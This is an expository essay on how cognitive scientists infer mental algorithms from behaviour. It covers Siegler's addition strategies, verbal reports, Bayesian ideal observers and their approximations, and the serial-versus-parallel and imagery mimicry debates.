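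According to Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, programs that diagnosed subtraction errors as faulty rules, or bugs, failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Some of these children may have had a bug but also made slips, or switched between bugs during the test. Others may have used a procedure that nobody had catalogued, or no consistent procedure.

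### The average that hid five strategies

Addition seemed to be a simpler case. In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman proposed that young children add small numbers by starting from the larger one and counting up. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". The number of counts equals the smaller number, so solution times should rise in a straight line with the smaller number. Studies found this pattern in Europe and North America, in both ordinary and special education. For about 15 years, researchers widely accepted that this was how first and second graders add.

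Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, describes how his 1987 study overturned this conclusion. He gave young children simple addition problems and measured their solution times, as earlier researchers had, but he also used the children's accounts of how they solved the problems. When he averaged the times over all trials, he got the same straight line. But the children reported five strategies, including remembering the answer and counting from one, and most children used at least three. The children reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

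Siegler then sorted the times by the strategy the child reported. On trials where children said they had counted up, the counting model accounted for 86% of the variation in solution times, more than in any earlier study. On trials with other strategies, it never accounted for as much as 40%.

It's easy to see how an average can mislead in this way. Suppose a child remembers the answer on half of all trials, which takes one second, and counts up on the other half, which takes one second plus another second for each count. If the smaller number is *m*, the average time in seconds is:

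½ × 1 + ½ × (1 + *m*) = 1 + *m*/2

This is a perfectly straight line, as the counting model predicts, but it wrongly suggests that the child always counts, and counts twice as fast as they really do. The average for 6 + 4 is 3 seconds, although every trial took either 1 second or 5.

So Groen and Parkman had identified a real procedure, but they wrongly thought that children used it consistently. Children also chose sensibly between strategies. They count up more often on 9 + 1, where it takes one count instead of the ten needed to count from one, than on 5 + 5, where it takes five instead of ten and each count is harder. Lemaire and Brun's *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems* later reported nine strategies among third and fifth graders. Anyone who averages over many inputs to a trained network, for instance to study how a language model does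 arithmetic, could also wrongly conclude that it uses one procedure consistently.

### Can people report how they did it?

Siegler's argument relies on asking children what they did, and psychologists have long disagreed about whether to trust such reports. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the processes behind their judgements and offer a plausible theory instead. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

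Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that people can accurately voice the thoughts they are attending to during a task, and often those they had moments before, but are much less reliable when they have to explain *why* they did something. On this view, the stockings study doesn't count against the DONALD recordings, because participants in the recordings only had to say what was on their mind.

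Siegler's results support a moderate version of this reply. The children's reports predicted how well the counting model would fit their solution times, which would be hard to explain if they had made the strategies up. In a later study, Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins gave nine four- and five-year-olds seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the children discovered how to count up from the larger number, but some of them said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. So it makes sense to treat a report as evidence about a process and check it against something else, such as timing or a video.

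Even an accurate report leaves out a lot. Simon and Newell estimated that people solving a problem aloud reach a new state of knowledge about every six seconds. They thought the mind's elementary processes take tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so dozens of them could run between one reported state and the next. A protocol can show that someone worked on column 2 before column 3, but not how they remembered that 5 + 5 is 10.

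### Twenty questions and complete models

Long before Siegler's study, Newell (1973), in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, told experimenters to "never average over methods". He admired the papers he was commenting on, but worried that work of this kind would never add up to a theory of the mind.

Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they were using to explain them, such as whether learning is gradual or all-or-none, and whether people process information serially or in parallel. Researchers seemed to think they could settle these questions one at a time, as in the game of twenty questions, but Newell thought that in practice they never did. For example, one question about how people recall different words played into each ear at once had led to hundreds of papers, and a new explanation had just appeared in *Science*.

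He blamed this partly on how differently people can do the same task, depending on their goals, their knowledge and small details of the experiment. If a theory describes only a memory store or a single comparison, and leaves out what decides which step comes next, someone can always explain a result by proposing another method. Newell called the missing part the control structure.

His main remedy was to build complete processing models, which are programs that perform the experimental task. Such a program has to specify every step, so it makes definite predictions about time and memory. He also suggested that researchers study one complex task thoroughly, or write a single program that performs many small tasks. A good partial example was Donald Dansereau's work on how people multiply numbers such as 17 × 638 in their heads. Dansereau's model had at least half a dozen adjustable quantities,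 such as the time needed to move a number into memory. He estimated them in separate small experiments, so he couldn't adjust them to fit the multiplication times.

The idea of a single program for many tasks grew into cognitive architectures, which are fixed sets of memories, processes and limits within which researchers model particular tasks. Newell spent the last decade of his life on one called Soar (National Academy of Sciences, *Allen Newell*, 2024). *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) describes another, ACT*, which kept if-then rules at its centre but added a notion of strength to account for variable behaviour and improvement with practice.

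Cooper and Peebles argue that architectures help because they restrict what a modeller can assume, and because researchers can connect an architecture's parts to the brain. ACT-R, the successor to ACT*, originally had one store for both the current goal and the current state of the problem. Brain scans then linked changes in the goal and changes in the problem state to different regions, and ACT-R's designers gave each its own store.

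Cooper and Peebles concede that an architecture doesn't usually determine how a person does a particular task. Even a complete model can be wrong. They describe a 2003 study by Cooper, Peter Yule and John Fox in which people learned to diagnose virtual patients by asking about symptoms. The researchers built three kinds of model: one that updated probabilities, one that strengthened associations between symptoms and diseases, and one that tested explicit hypotheses. Each needed its own extra assumptions, such as a bias towards confirming a diagnosis or a memory that decays over time. With those assumptions, all three reproduced the main features of people's behaviour.

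## How is an algorithm chosen once the optimal answer is known?

One of the three models that Cooper, Yule and Fox built for the diagnosis task updated probabilities as each symptom came in. Many psychologists start from a model of this kind because probability theory gives the best possible answer when information is uncertain. John Anderson called this method rational analysis. The modeller specifies people's goals and environment, derives the behaviour that would best achieve those goals there, and compares it with what people do. A model that gives the best possible response to each stimulus is called an ideal observer. Researchers have since compared trained networks with ideal observers in much the same way.

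An ideal observer belongs to Marr's computational level, so it does not specify an algorithm. *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science* (Zednik and Jäkel, 2016) describes how modellers get from an ideal observer to an algorithm.

### Sorting bars

In their example, a participant sees white bars one at a time and says whether each belongs to category A or category B. Both categories are equally common. The lengths of the A bars follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. The B bars have a mean of 12 cm and the same spread. Some A bars are longer than some B bars, so nobody can get every answer right.

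Bayes' rule says how to combine what the participant knew beforehand with the length they see:

odds of B against A = (how common B is ÷ how common A is) × (how often B bars have this length ÷ how often A bars do)

The first factor is 1 because the categories are equally common. For these two bell curves, the second factor is *e*^(2(*x* − 11)), where *x* is the length in centimetres. The odds of B are even at 11 cm and *e* to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, at 11.5 cm, so the probability of B at 11.5 cm is 2.72/3.72, or about 0.73. If all mistakes are equally bad, the ideal observer answers A below 11 cm and B above it, and still gets about 16% of the bars wrong.

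There are at least two ways to produce these answers. One is to calculate both probabilities for each bar and choose the larger. Another is to remember the number 11 and check whether each bar is longer than that. Both give the same answer for every bar, but the second doesn't use probabilities.

If the experimenter now makes 80% of the bars A bars, the odds of B at 11.5 cm fall to 2.72 × ¼ = 0.68 to 1, so A becomes the better answer. The best criterion moves up to 11 + ½ ln 4, or about 11.69 cm. Someone who calculates with the new proportions will move their criterion there and get 11% wrong, while someone who keeps using 11 cm will still get 16% wrong.

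This test can rule out a fixed criterion, but people might use one that moves. Suppose a participant raises the criterion slightly whenever they call an A bar B, and lowers it by the same amount whenever they call a B bar A. It will settle where the two mistakes happen equally often, which is at 11 cm when the categories are equally common and about 11.45 cm when 80% of the bars are A. In the 80% case, the participant gets 11.7% wrong, which is nearly as good as the ideal observer, without representing any probabilities. Zednik and Jäkel cite several published learning rules that work without representing probability distributions. An experiment could test whether people's criterion is at 11.45 cm or at the ideal observer's 11.69 cm, but a difference of a quarter of a centimetre is easy to miss if people judge lengths imprecisely.

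### When people miss the optimum

Suppose a participant settles at 11.45 cm. A modeller can still call this optimal by assuming the participant believes that 71% of the bars are A bars, since 11.45 cm is the best criterion for someone with that belief. Zednik and Jäkel call such changes to an ideal observer "tweaks" and describe four kinds.

The modeller adds a limitation to the ideal observer. Real participants' answers usually shift gradually from A to B as the bar's length changes, rather than switching abruptly at one length, perhaps because they can't tell an 11.1 cm bar from an 11 cm bar without a ruler. The modeller can add noise to the ideal observer's measurements and work out what would be optimal given that noise.

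Other tweaks explain a bias, such as answering A too often. Perhaps short things are more common outside the laboratory and the participant has adapted to that. In 2003, Yang and Purves tested a similar idea by measuring the distances of objects in everyday scenes with a laser scanner, and found that some well-known illusions of space made sense as adaptations to those distances. Or perhaps the participant has a false belief about the bars, or different preferences. For example, a left-handed person may find the A button easier to press. Beliefs and preferences are interchangeable here. Someone who thinks A bars are four times as common as B bars and someone who minds misclassifying an A bar four times as much as misclassifying a B bar will both put the criterion at 11.69 cm.

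Finally, the modeller can give up on optimality and let the model respond at random or make systematic errors.

There are no accepted standards for deciding which tweak to use. But the adaptation Yang and Purves proposed is more convincing than a belief inferred from a participant's own answers, because they measured the environment independently of the illusions they wanted to explain.

### Five ways to look for an algorithm

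Even when an ideal observer fits well, there are far too many possible algorithms to try them all. Zednik and Jäkel compare the modeller to one of Herbert Simon's problem solvers, who has to search a huge space with rules of thumb, and they identify five such rules.

Modellers often reuse the mathematics of the ideal observer. They worked out the optimal answer by applying Bayes' rule, so they propose that the brain applies Bayes' rule too. This leads to the Bayesian coding hypothesis, which is that the brain represents probability distributions and calculates with them. But the modeller could have written the same ideal observer as "answer B above 11 cm", and reusing that mathematics would have suggested a stored criterion, so the proposed algorithm depends on how the modeller happened to write down the optimum. In 2006, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues wrote that near-optimal behaviour "implies"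 that neurons represent and combine probability distributions. Zednik and Jäkel call this inference untenable, and the bar task is enough to show that they are right.

Modellers also borrow candidate algorithms from statistics and machine learning, where researchers have spent decades looking for practical ways to calculate with probabilities. An earlier example of such borrowing is signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint stimuli and which drew on engineers' work on radar and sonar.

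A third approach is to prefer an algorithm that could handle many tasks. This favours Bayesian coding over a stored criterion of 11 cm, which is useful only for these bars. But it's a weak reason for thinking that people use Bayesian coding on the bars, because the candidate algorithms that have done well so far don't look very unified: a stored criterion for some perceptual decisions, comparison with remembered examples for others, and random search for learning theories.

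Modellers can also prefer algorithms that fit what psychologists know about memory and attention. Exemplar models, which rely on stored cases, had a long record in psychology before anyone proposed using them to approximate Bayesian inference. In the bar task, a participant could add up how similar the new bar is to each A bar they remember, do the same for the B bars, and choose the category with the larger total. If A bars are four times as common, the participant will remember about four times as many of them, so the total for A will rise without any separate calculation.

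The last approach is to ask what neurons could easily do. Bayes' rule requires multiplication, but multiplying numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms. For the 11.5 cm bar with 80% A bars, the log odds of B are 1 − 1.39 = −0.39, which is negative, so the answer is A. If firing rates represent logarithms of probabilities, a neuron could apply Bayes' rule by adding up its inputs. Zednik and Jäkel think this very likely influenced the choice of logarithms as the representation, so ideas about neurons can shape ideas about the algorithm, as well as the reverse. Another proposal is that neurons produce random samples from a distribution, and some researchers interpret the brain's spontaneous activity as a sign of this.

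None of these approaches provides evidence that an algorithm is correct. Zednik and Jäkel defend them as ways to generate hypotheses to test, which is a large part of modelling. They trust psychological plausibility and neural implementation more than the others, because these draw on findings about minds and brains. Borrowing a tool from statistics mostly reflects which tools the modeller knows.

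### Three approximations to one model

Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, borrowed such tools to improve one of the earliest rational analyses, Anderson's model of how people learn categories. In this model, a learner groups objects into clusters and uses the clusters to predict an object's unseen properties, such as its label. The learner doesn't know in advance how many clusters there are. Large clusters tend to grow. At one setting, for example, if the first two objects are in the same cluster, the third has a two-thirds chance of joining them and a one-third chance of starting its own, before the learner considers its features.

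An ideal learner would consider every possible grouping. Three objects allow only 5, but ten allow 115,975 and sixteen allow more than ten billion. People can't be checking them all, so Sanborn and colleagues considered three ways of approximating the answer:

- Anderson's own algorithm puts each new object in the most probable cluster, given the clusters so far, and never moves it again.
- Gibbs sampling starts with all the objects in some arbitrary grouping. It takes one object out, puts it back in a randomly chosen cluster, with more probable clusters more likely to win, and does this over and over for every object.
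- A particle filter takes objects one at a time and keeps a fixed number of groupings, called particles. It also chooses clusters at random according to their probabilities.

A particle filter with a single particle is very close to Anderson's algorithm. If a new object belongs to one cluster with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4, Anderson's algorithm always picks the first, while the particle filter picks it 60% of the time.

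Sanborn and colleagues didn't compare Gibbs sampling with human data because the algorithm needs all the objects at once and must restart when another arrives, whereas most categorization experiments show people one object at a time. They thought it could still be a reasonable model of someone sorting a pile of objects.

The order in which people saw objects helped distinguish the other two algorithms. In an experiment by Anderson and Michael Matessa, 40 people studied 16 objects with four features each. The first eight objects emphasised either the first two features or the last two. Afterwards, the participants saw all 16 on a sheet of paper and divided them into two groups of eight.

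| | Grouped by a feature emphasised early |
|---|---|
| People | 62.5% |
| Anderson's algorithm | 100% |
| Particle filter, 1 particle | 63% |
| Particle filter, 100 particles | 52% |

The exact Bayesian model predicts no effect of order because it evaluates all the objects together. The algorithms predict one because, if the early objects suggest a grouping, later objects can only extend it. With 100 particles, some alternative groupings remain available, and the effect nearly disappears.

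The single particle matches people almost perfectly, but with 40 participants the margin of error on 62.5% is about 15 percentage points. The experiment is strong evidence against Anderson's algorithm, which never varies, but only weak evidence for one particle over a hundred. Sanborn and colleagues also found that 100 particles produced about the same order effect as one when they changed a setting to favour the more probable clusters. They didn't conclude that people necessarily keep a single grouping in mind.

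Better evidence for random choice comes from categories with outliers, objects that look as if they belong to the other category. In experiments by David Smith and John Paul Minda, people at first put the outliers in the wrong category and later learned to get them right. Anderson's algorithm seems to reproduce this, but only when researchers average over many runs with different orders. In individual runs, the cluster it first chose for an outlier perfectly predicted every later choice. Averaging hid children's addition strategies in the same way. The particle filter with one particle did show the change within individual runs, because an outlier sometimes landed in a new cluster of its own and then tended to return there. The particle filter also fitted the data from these experiments better than Anderson's algorithm at all 80 combinations of settings that Sanborn and colleagues tried.

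On a classic experiment by Medin and Schaffer, Anderson's algorithm did better, with a best correlation with people's ratings of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a particle filter with a single particle. The case for the particle filter is that it does about as well as Anderson's algorithm on the older data and better where their predictions clearly differ.

A group can therefore look more rational than any of its members. A single-particle learner can end up with an extreme grouping, but the average over many such learners comes close to the ideal. So researchers who find near-optimal behaviour when they average over participants can't conclude that each participant is near-optimal.

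### Should the ideal take time and effort into account?

In resource-rational analysis, the modeller looks for the algorithm that gives the best results after subtracting a penalty for the time, memory and effort it uses. The particle filter looks like a poor version of the ideal learner if that penalty is left out. Once it is included, someone who falls short of the ideal observer may be making good use of a limited mind.

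The 11.5 cm bar discussed earlier is a B with probability 0.73. A participant who can't calculate this number might instead draw random samples from the two possibilities, so that B comes to mind 73% of the time, and answer with the majority. One sample gives the right answer 61% of the time, five samples 67%, and an unlimited number 73%. If each bar takes two seconds plus one second per sample, a participant who faced only bars like this would get about 12 right per minute with one sample and about 6 with five. Answering from a single sample is therefore the better policy, even though it is less accurate on each bar.

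If a sample takes only a hundredth of a second, taking five samples gives about 20 right answers per minute, against 18 for taking one. So the analysis gives a definite answer only if the modeller knows how much time or other resources thinking uses. If they choose that amount to fit the behaviour, resource-rational analysis has the same weakness as any other adjustment. Measuring the amount in a separate task would make the analysis a much stronger test. In *A boundedly rational model for category learning*, Houser points out that researchers usually evaluate models of category learning by their accuracy, which favours precise representations.

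Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist, adds a more basic requirement, that a candidate algorithm must run in a realistic amount of time. This rules out some theories at the computational level too, because people can't be computing a function that no feasible algorithm computes. For example, checking all the groupings of 20 objects at a billion per second would take about 14 hours, and 25 objects would take almost 150 years. Faster neurons wouldn't help much, because adding a few objects multiplies the work by thousands.

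Van Rooij and Johan Kwisthout object that approximating Bayesian inference can be intractable too, so it isn't enough to say that people only approximate the optimal answer. Particle filters and Gibbs sampling are guaranteed to approach the right answer with enough samples, but the number needed might be astronomical. The modeller therefore has to say what makes the problem easier in the cases people face. For example, exact inference about a set of causes is fast if each cause connects to only a few others in a roughly tree-like pattern, and researchers can check whether the environment has that structure.

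Tractability eliminates candidates without choosing between the survivors. Both the stored criterion and the full calculation are trivially fast in the bar task.

### Jones and Love's criticism

By 2011, Bayesian models had become popular enough to attract a backlash. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) argued that much of this work tried to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without psychological mechanisms. They compared it to behaviourism, which had also set mechanisms aside. They complained that modellers rarely measured the environments they made assumptions about, and rarely compared several Bayesian models of the same task. They said that Bayes' rule is simple, and that the important assumptions were often hidden in the set of hypotheses or the approximation algorithm. They wanted modellers to develop rational analyses together with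 theories of mechanism, an approach they called "Bayesian Enlightenment".

Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that nobody held the view Jones and Love were attacking, and that Bayesian researchers already cared about algorithms, neural circuits and comparing models. *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011) agreed that the field should integrate the two kinds of theory, but argued that this integration depends on doing the abstract analysis first. Jones and Love (2011) responded in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, where they continued to ask researchers to separate advances in mathematics from contributions to psychological theory.

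Chater and colleagues could point to the work on particle filters, which compared algorithms explicitly. But that work also supports Jones and Love's complaint about hidden assumptions. Anderson's rational model was known for predicting order effects, but those predictions came entirely from the approximation he used to run it. Zednik and Jäkel side mostly with the Bayesians and consider "fundamentalism" a straw man, but they concede that, outside perception and category learning, researchers have still rarely gone from an ideal observer to a well-supported mechanism.

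Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, among other critics, object to after-the-fact fitting and called Bayesian models "just-so stories". Zednik and Jäkel reply that different tweaks suggest different mechanisms, which researchers can test. In the bar task, a gradual switch from A to B could come from noise in judging length or from random responding. A ruler should make the switch abrupt if the cause is noise, but leave it gradual if the cause is random responding. This reply is a good answer only when researchers run the test instead of stopping once the curve fits.

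### Testing Bayes' rule at two levels

Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, think the debate has stalled partly because people disagree about which level the word "Bayesian" refers to. A modeller may use a Bayesian model only to describe the problem people are solving, but readers can easily take a good fit to mean that people use Bayes' rule. Xue and Rahnev propose to treat these as two separate claims. Their "explicit-Bayes hypothesis" is the claim about the algorithm, that people apply Bayes' rule as a step in reaching their answers. The hypothesis allows them to apply it with false beliefs or the wrong rewards.

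To test this, researchers would fit both kinds of model to the same task and see which does better. The two kinds can mimic each other over a narrow range of conditions, as the bar task shows, so Xue and Rahnev recommend a simple task with many conditions. For example, participants could judge which way a striped patch tilts in 64 conditions, combining four prior probabilities, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast. An algorithm that matches Bayes' rule in one condition may fail to match it in another.

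They consider confidence the most promising place to start, because a person's stated confidence is close to the probability that Bayes' rule calculates. In the comparisons they cite, including their own, models in which confidence depends on the strength of the sensory evidence have done better than models that apply Bayes' rule, though they call these findings preliminary. Even if explicit Bayesian models failed in many areas, ideal observers could still explain why people's behaviour suits the task.

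Sorting models into Bayesian and non-Bayesian algorithms may be harder than Xue and Rahnev suggest. They would count certain sampling-based models as non-Bayesian at the algorithmic level. But the particle filter for categories explicitly uses Bayes' rule each time a new object arrives, multiplying a prior by a likelihood and then picking a cluster at random from the result, though it only approximates the Bayesian answer to the whole problem.

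## How far can behaviour identify the algorithm?

Xue and Rahnev's proposal to compare algorithms across many conditions works only if the algorithms predict different behaviour in at least one of them. In the 1970s, James Townsend and John Anderson each showed that the usual data couldn't settle a question psychologists were working on, because two different algorithms could produce the same measured behaviour, a problem known as mimicry. Townsend's question was whether people process several items one at a time (serially) or all at once (in parallel), and Anderson's was whether mental images are more like pictures or descriptions.

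### Scanning memory

An unusually clean experiment supported serial search. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) showed eight students a series of one to six different digits. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The students pulled one lever if it had been in the series and another if it hadn't. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so their answers revealed almost nothing about how they searched their memories. Their response times were more informative.

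The average time rose by 37.9 milliseconds for each extra digit in the series. In a second experiment, six students each memorised sets of one, two and four digits and used each set for 180 trials in a row. The rise was 38.3 milliseconds per digit, so practice with a set didn't seem to speed up the search. In both experiments, a straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages.

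Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, at about 38 milliseconds per comparison. This is roughly four times as fast as people can silently say digits, so the search is probably not inner speech.

Sternberg thought that people search the whole list even after they have found the digit they are looking for. With six digits in memory, a "no" takes six comparisons, but a "yes" would take only 3.5 on average if the search stopped at a match. For *n* digits the average would be (*n* + 1)/2, so the line for "yes" should rise half as steeply as the line for "no". In the second experiment the two slopes differed by only 1.6 milliseconds per digit, well within the margin of error. In the first they differed by 9.6, mostly because "yes" answers were unusually fast for one-digit lists. For two to six digits the difference was 3.1, which was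 not significant.

Making every comparison before checking for a match can be faster than stopping at the first match. Suppose a comparison takes 38 milliseconds, and checking for a match takes 100 and interrupts the search. With four digits, making all the comparisons and checking once takes 4 × 38 + 100 = 252 milliseconds. Checking after every comparison and stopping at a match takes 2.5 × 138 = 345 milliseconds on average.

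### The same times from a parallel process

Sternberg also considered whether people compare the test digit with all the remembered digits at once. If the comparisons took varying amounts of time, people could answer "no" only after the slowest one finished, and the slowest of six comparisons tends to take longer than the slowest of two. So even a parallel search could take longer with more digits.

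But the slowest of several simultaneous comparisons wouldn't take enough longer to explain the observed rise. Suppose that each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average and that its duration is exponentially distributed, so an unfinished comparison is equally likely to finish in the next instant however long it has been running. The slowest of two then takes 57 milliseconds on average and the slowest of six takes 93, whereas six comparisons in a row take 228. The observed rise also exceeded a more general upper limit that Sternberg used, which doesn't depend on the exponential assumption.

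Sternberg's result ruled out independent parallel comparisons whose speed doesn't depend on how many there are. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, points out that it did not rule out the large class of parallel processes with limited capacity, in which each item gets less of it when there are more items. He and others had noticed soon after Sternberg's paper that such processes could produce the same straight-line increase in response time.

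A simple case shows why. Suppose that all *n* comparisons start together and share a fixed capacity *v*, measured in comparisons per millisecond. Whenever one finishes, it releases its share to the others. If *k* comparisons are unfinished, each runs at a rate of *v*/*k*. The time until the next one finishes is the shortest of *k* exponential durations, which is itself exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of the separate rates:

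*k* × *v*/*k* = *v*

The *k* cancels, so every gap between one completion and the next is exponential with rate *v* and lasts 1/*v* on average. All *n* comparisons together take *n*/*v*. A serial process that completes comparisons one at a time at rate *v* has exactly the same gaps and the same total. Here are the averages for four digits with *v* set to one comparison per 38 milliseconds:

| Unfinished comparisons | Time each would need at its current share (ms) | Time until the next one finishes (ms) |
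|---|---|---|
| 4 | 152 | 38 |
| 3 | 114 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 38 |
| 1 | 38 | 38 |

The two processes have the same average time and the same spread of times, so collecting more data wouldn't distinguish them. The equal slopes for "yes" and "no" suggest that people wait for all the comparisons to finish, but they could do this as easily in a parallel search as in a serial one.

Townsend concludes that in this kind of experiment a flat line can be strong evidence for parallel processing, but a rising line mainly shows that capacity is limited. He complained in 1990 that many researchers still took a rising line as a sign of serial processing, sometimes because they considered it the simpler explanation, which he didn't think was always true. For example, when practice makes the line nearly flat, it seems more natural to suppose that a parallel process has gained capacity than that a serial process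 has become parallel.

### Pictures or descriptions?

The dispute about mental imagery had a similar structure. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard had shown people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. People took longer the further a letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. Propositional theorists, including Anderson, thought instead that people store what they see, read and hear in the same abstract format, as statements about parts and relations.

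Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the matter, because a change of representation can be offset by a change of process. He divided a theory into three processes. Encoding, *E*, turns a stimulus *S* into an internal representation. Transformation, *T*, turns one representation into another. Decoding, *D*, turns the final representation into a response. Now take any different format and a translation *f* that gives each old representation its own counterpart in the new format, with *f*⁻¹ translating back. A rival theory can use these processes:

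- *E*\* encodes the stimulus as before and translates the result with *f*.
- *T*\* translates back with *f*⁻¹, applies *T*, and translates the result with *f*.
- *D*\* translates back with *f*⁻¹ and applies *D*.

Each translation is undone by the next step, so the response is the same:

*D*\*(*T*\*(*E*\*(*S*))) = *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*)))

The rival also has the same number of steps, so it predicts the same response times if each step takes as long as the one it replaces.

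Under the picture theory, a system might store a tilted letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turn the grid by a small angle at each step until it is upright, and compare it with a stored letter. Under the rival theory, the system would store a list of line segments, their lengths and angles, and the direction in which the letter points. It could then rotate the letter by changing only the number for the direction, a few degrees at each step.

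Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz, who favoured images, objected that a description need not change gradually, because replacing "left" with "right" and so on could turn a letter upside down in one step. Anderson replied that a picture need not change gradually either, since a computer can rotate a grid by 180° as easily as by 10°. Both theories need an extra assumption about the process to explain the small steps.

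He gave the same reply to an experiment in which Kosslyn found that people take longer to check a detail of an object when they imagine the object small. Small images may be too coarse to show the detail, or people may call up fewer statements about an object when they imagine it small. Neither assumption follows from the format of the mental representation.

### Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn object

Marr's cash register illustrates how much the argument depends on timing. Suppose a machine adds 1 to 127 and each carry takes a noticeable amount of time. The sum needs no carries in decimal, but it needs seven in binary, where 127 is 1111111. Timing the machine on a range of sums would quickly suggest which notation it uses. Anderson's construction still allows a binary machine to mimic the decimal one by translating each number into decimal, adding, and translating back. But the translations would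 have to be too fast to notice, and the binary machine would then contain a decimal adder.

Anderson acknowledged that his proof needs such assumptions about speed. He thought they would seldom matter in practice, because the rival can usually do the job more directly, as with the tilted letters.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. Among other things, he objected to translating between the states of two rival theories, because those states need not correspond one to one. For example, a description that records only that a lamp is left of a chair can't replace a picture that also contains the distance between them. Anderson's theorem excludes such cases, so it shows at most that *some* propositional theory can match a given picture theory, not that the ones psychologists had proposed could. Hayes-Roth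 also argued that differences in representation can produce qualitative differences in performance.

Anderson's argument helped critics of picture theories, but Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic, thought the question had an answer. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) separates a system's outputs from evidence about the steps that produce them. Two theories are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs in the same way. Suppose two theories predict the same response times, but one calculates them from an equation while in the other they reflect the number of operations performed. Pylyshyn says psychologists would rightly prefer the second, although both fit the data.

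This is a good reason to prefer a theory, but it assumes that more operations take more time. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* examines this kind of evidence, which Pylyshyn regarded as the main way to choose between programs with the same outputs. Such evidence can mislead. For example, Pylyshyn mentions the failure of an early theory in linguistics, which assumed that a sentence is harder to understand when more grammatical rules are needed to derive it. When such a prediction fails, the rules may not be steps in the mind, or the times of the steps may not simply add up.

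Anderson also considered constraints other than behaviour. Simplicity seemed to favour a single abstract format, because one set of laws could then cover both pictures and words. Efficiency seemed to favour several formats. His example was the programming language INTERLISP, which had added arrays and strings to the lists of its predecessor because lists handled some kinds of information very inefficiently. He found the efficiency argument compelling, but it conflicted with the argument from simplicity. He hoped that research could at least establish whether people use one format or several, even if it couldn't identify the formats without decisive physiological evidence.

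In the meantime, he advised psychologists to build a model that accounts for the data and not to worry about its equivalents, because any experiment that refutes the model refutes them too. This is sensible advice for predicting behaviour, but following it means giving up on finding out which algorithm people use.

### Designs that separate serial from parallel

Townsend recommended experiments in which serial and parallel processing would give different results. In a factorial design, the experimenter keeps the number of items fixed and slows the processing of each item separately, for example by dimming it. Suppose there are two items, and each takes 100 milliseconds normally and 150 when slowed. The last column of the table shows whether slowing the second item adds more time or less when the first is already slowed. Each entry is the time with both slowed, minus twice the time with one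 slowed, plus the time with neither slowed.

| Process | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both must finish | 200 | 250 | 300 | 0 |
| Parallel, both must finish | 100 | 150 | 150 | −50 |
| Serial, one is enough | 100 | 125 | 150 | 0 |
| Parallel, one is enough | 100 | 100 | 150 | +50 |

(In the third row, people start with either item equally often.) Real processing times vary, but Townsend and his colleagues proved that parallel processes still give a negative interaction when both items must finish, provided the items' times are independent. Townsend and George Nozawa proved that the interaction is positive when only one item has to finish.

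Townsend and Nozawa later compared whole distributions of response times, which can also separate the two serial cases. In the first row of the table, people have finished by 225 milliseconds after the start only if neither item was slowed. Applying the same calculation to the proportion of unfinished trials gives 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. At 275 milliseconds, only trials with both items slowed are unfinished, and the result is +1. In the third row, the result is 0 at all times.

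All this assumes selective influence, meaning that dimming one item affects only the processing of that item. The shared-capacity process described earlier violates this assumption, because a slow item uses its share of the capacity for longer. Suppose one item needs 100 milliseconds at full capacity and the other needs 150. With half the capacity each, the first finishes after 200 milliseconds. By then the second has had the equivalent of 100 milliseconds at full capacity. It now gets all the capacity and needs another 50, so both are done at 250 milliseconds, as in a serial process. The interaction is therefore 0 when both must finish, and the experimenter would wrongly call the process serial.

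The predictions differ when one item is enough to answer, because no capacity has been released by the time the first item finishes. The times are then 200 with neither item slowed, 200 with one slowed and 300 with both slowed, an interaction of +100. So the experimenter needs a task in which people stop at the first item, which the students Sternberg tested apparently didn't do.

Townsend describes several other designs, each with its own assumptions:

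| Design | Serial processing predicts | Parallel processing predicts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only targets and vary how many there are | The same time, because one target is enough | Usually faster answers with more targets | People stop at the first target |
| Show five items together for 200 ms, or one by one for 40 ms each | About equal accuracy | Better accuracy when they appear together | Showing items one by one doesn't disturb serial processing |
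| Cut processing short and ask for a second guess about each item | At most one item is partly processed | Several items may be partly processed | The second guess depends on what people saw, not on their first guess |
| Ask three different questions about pairs of patterns | Certain sums of average times are equal | Those sums differ | People process the patterns in the same way for all three questions |

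The first design can't detect the shared-capacity process. If all the items are targets, the first comparison to finish takes 1/*v* on average, however many items there are. Equal times therefore aren't good evidence for serial processing, although faster answers with more targets are evidence for parallel processing. The third design can detect shared capacity because it uses accuracy to measure unfinished processing, though a process that switches rapidly between items would also leave several of them partly processed.

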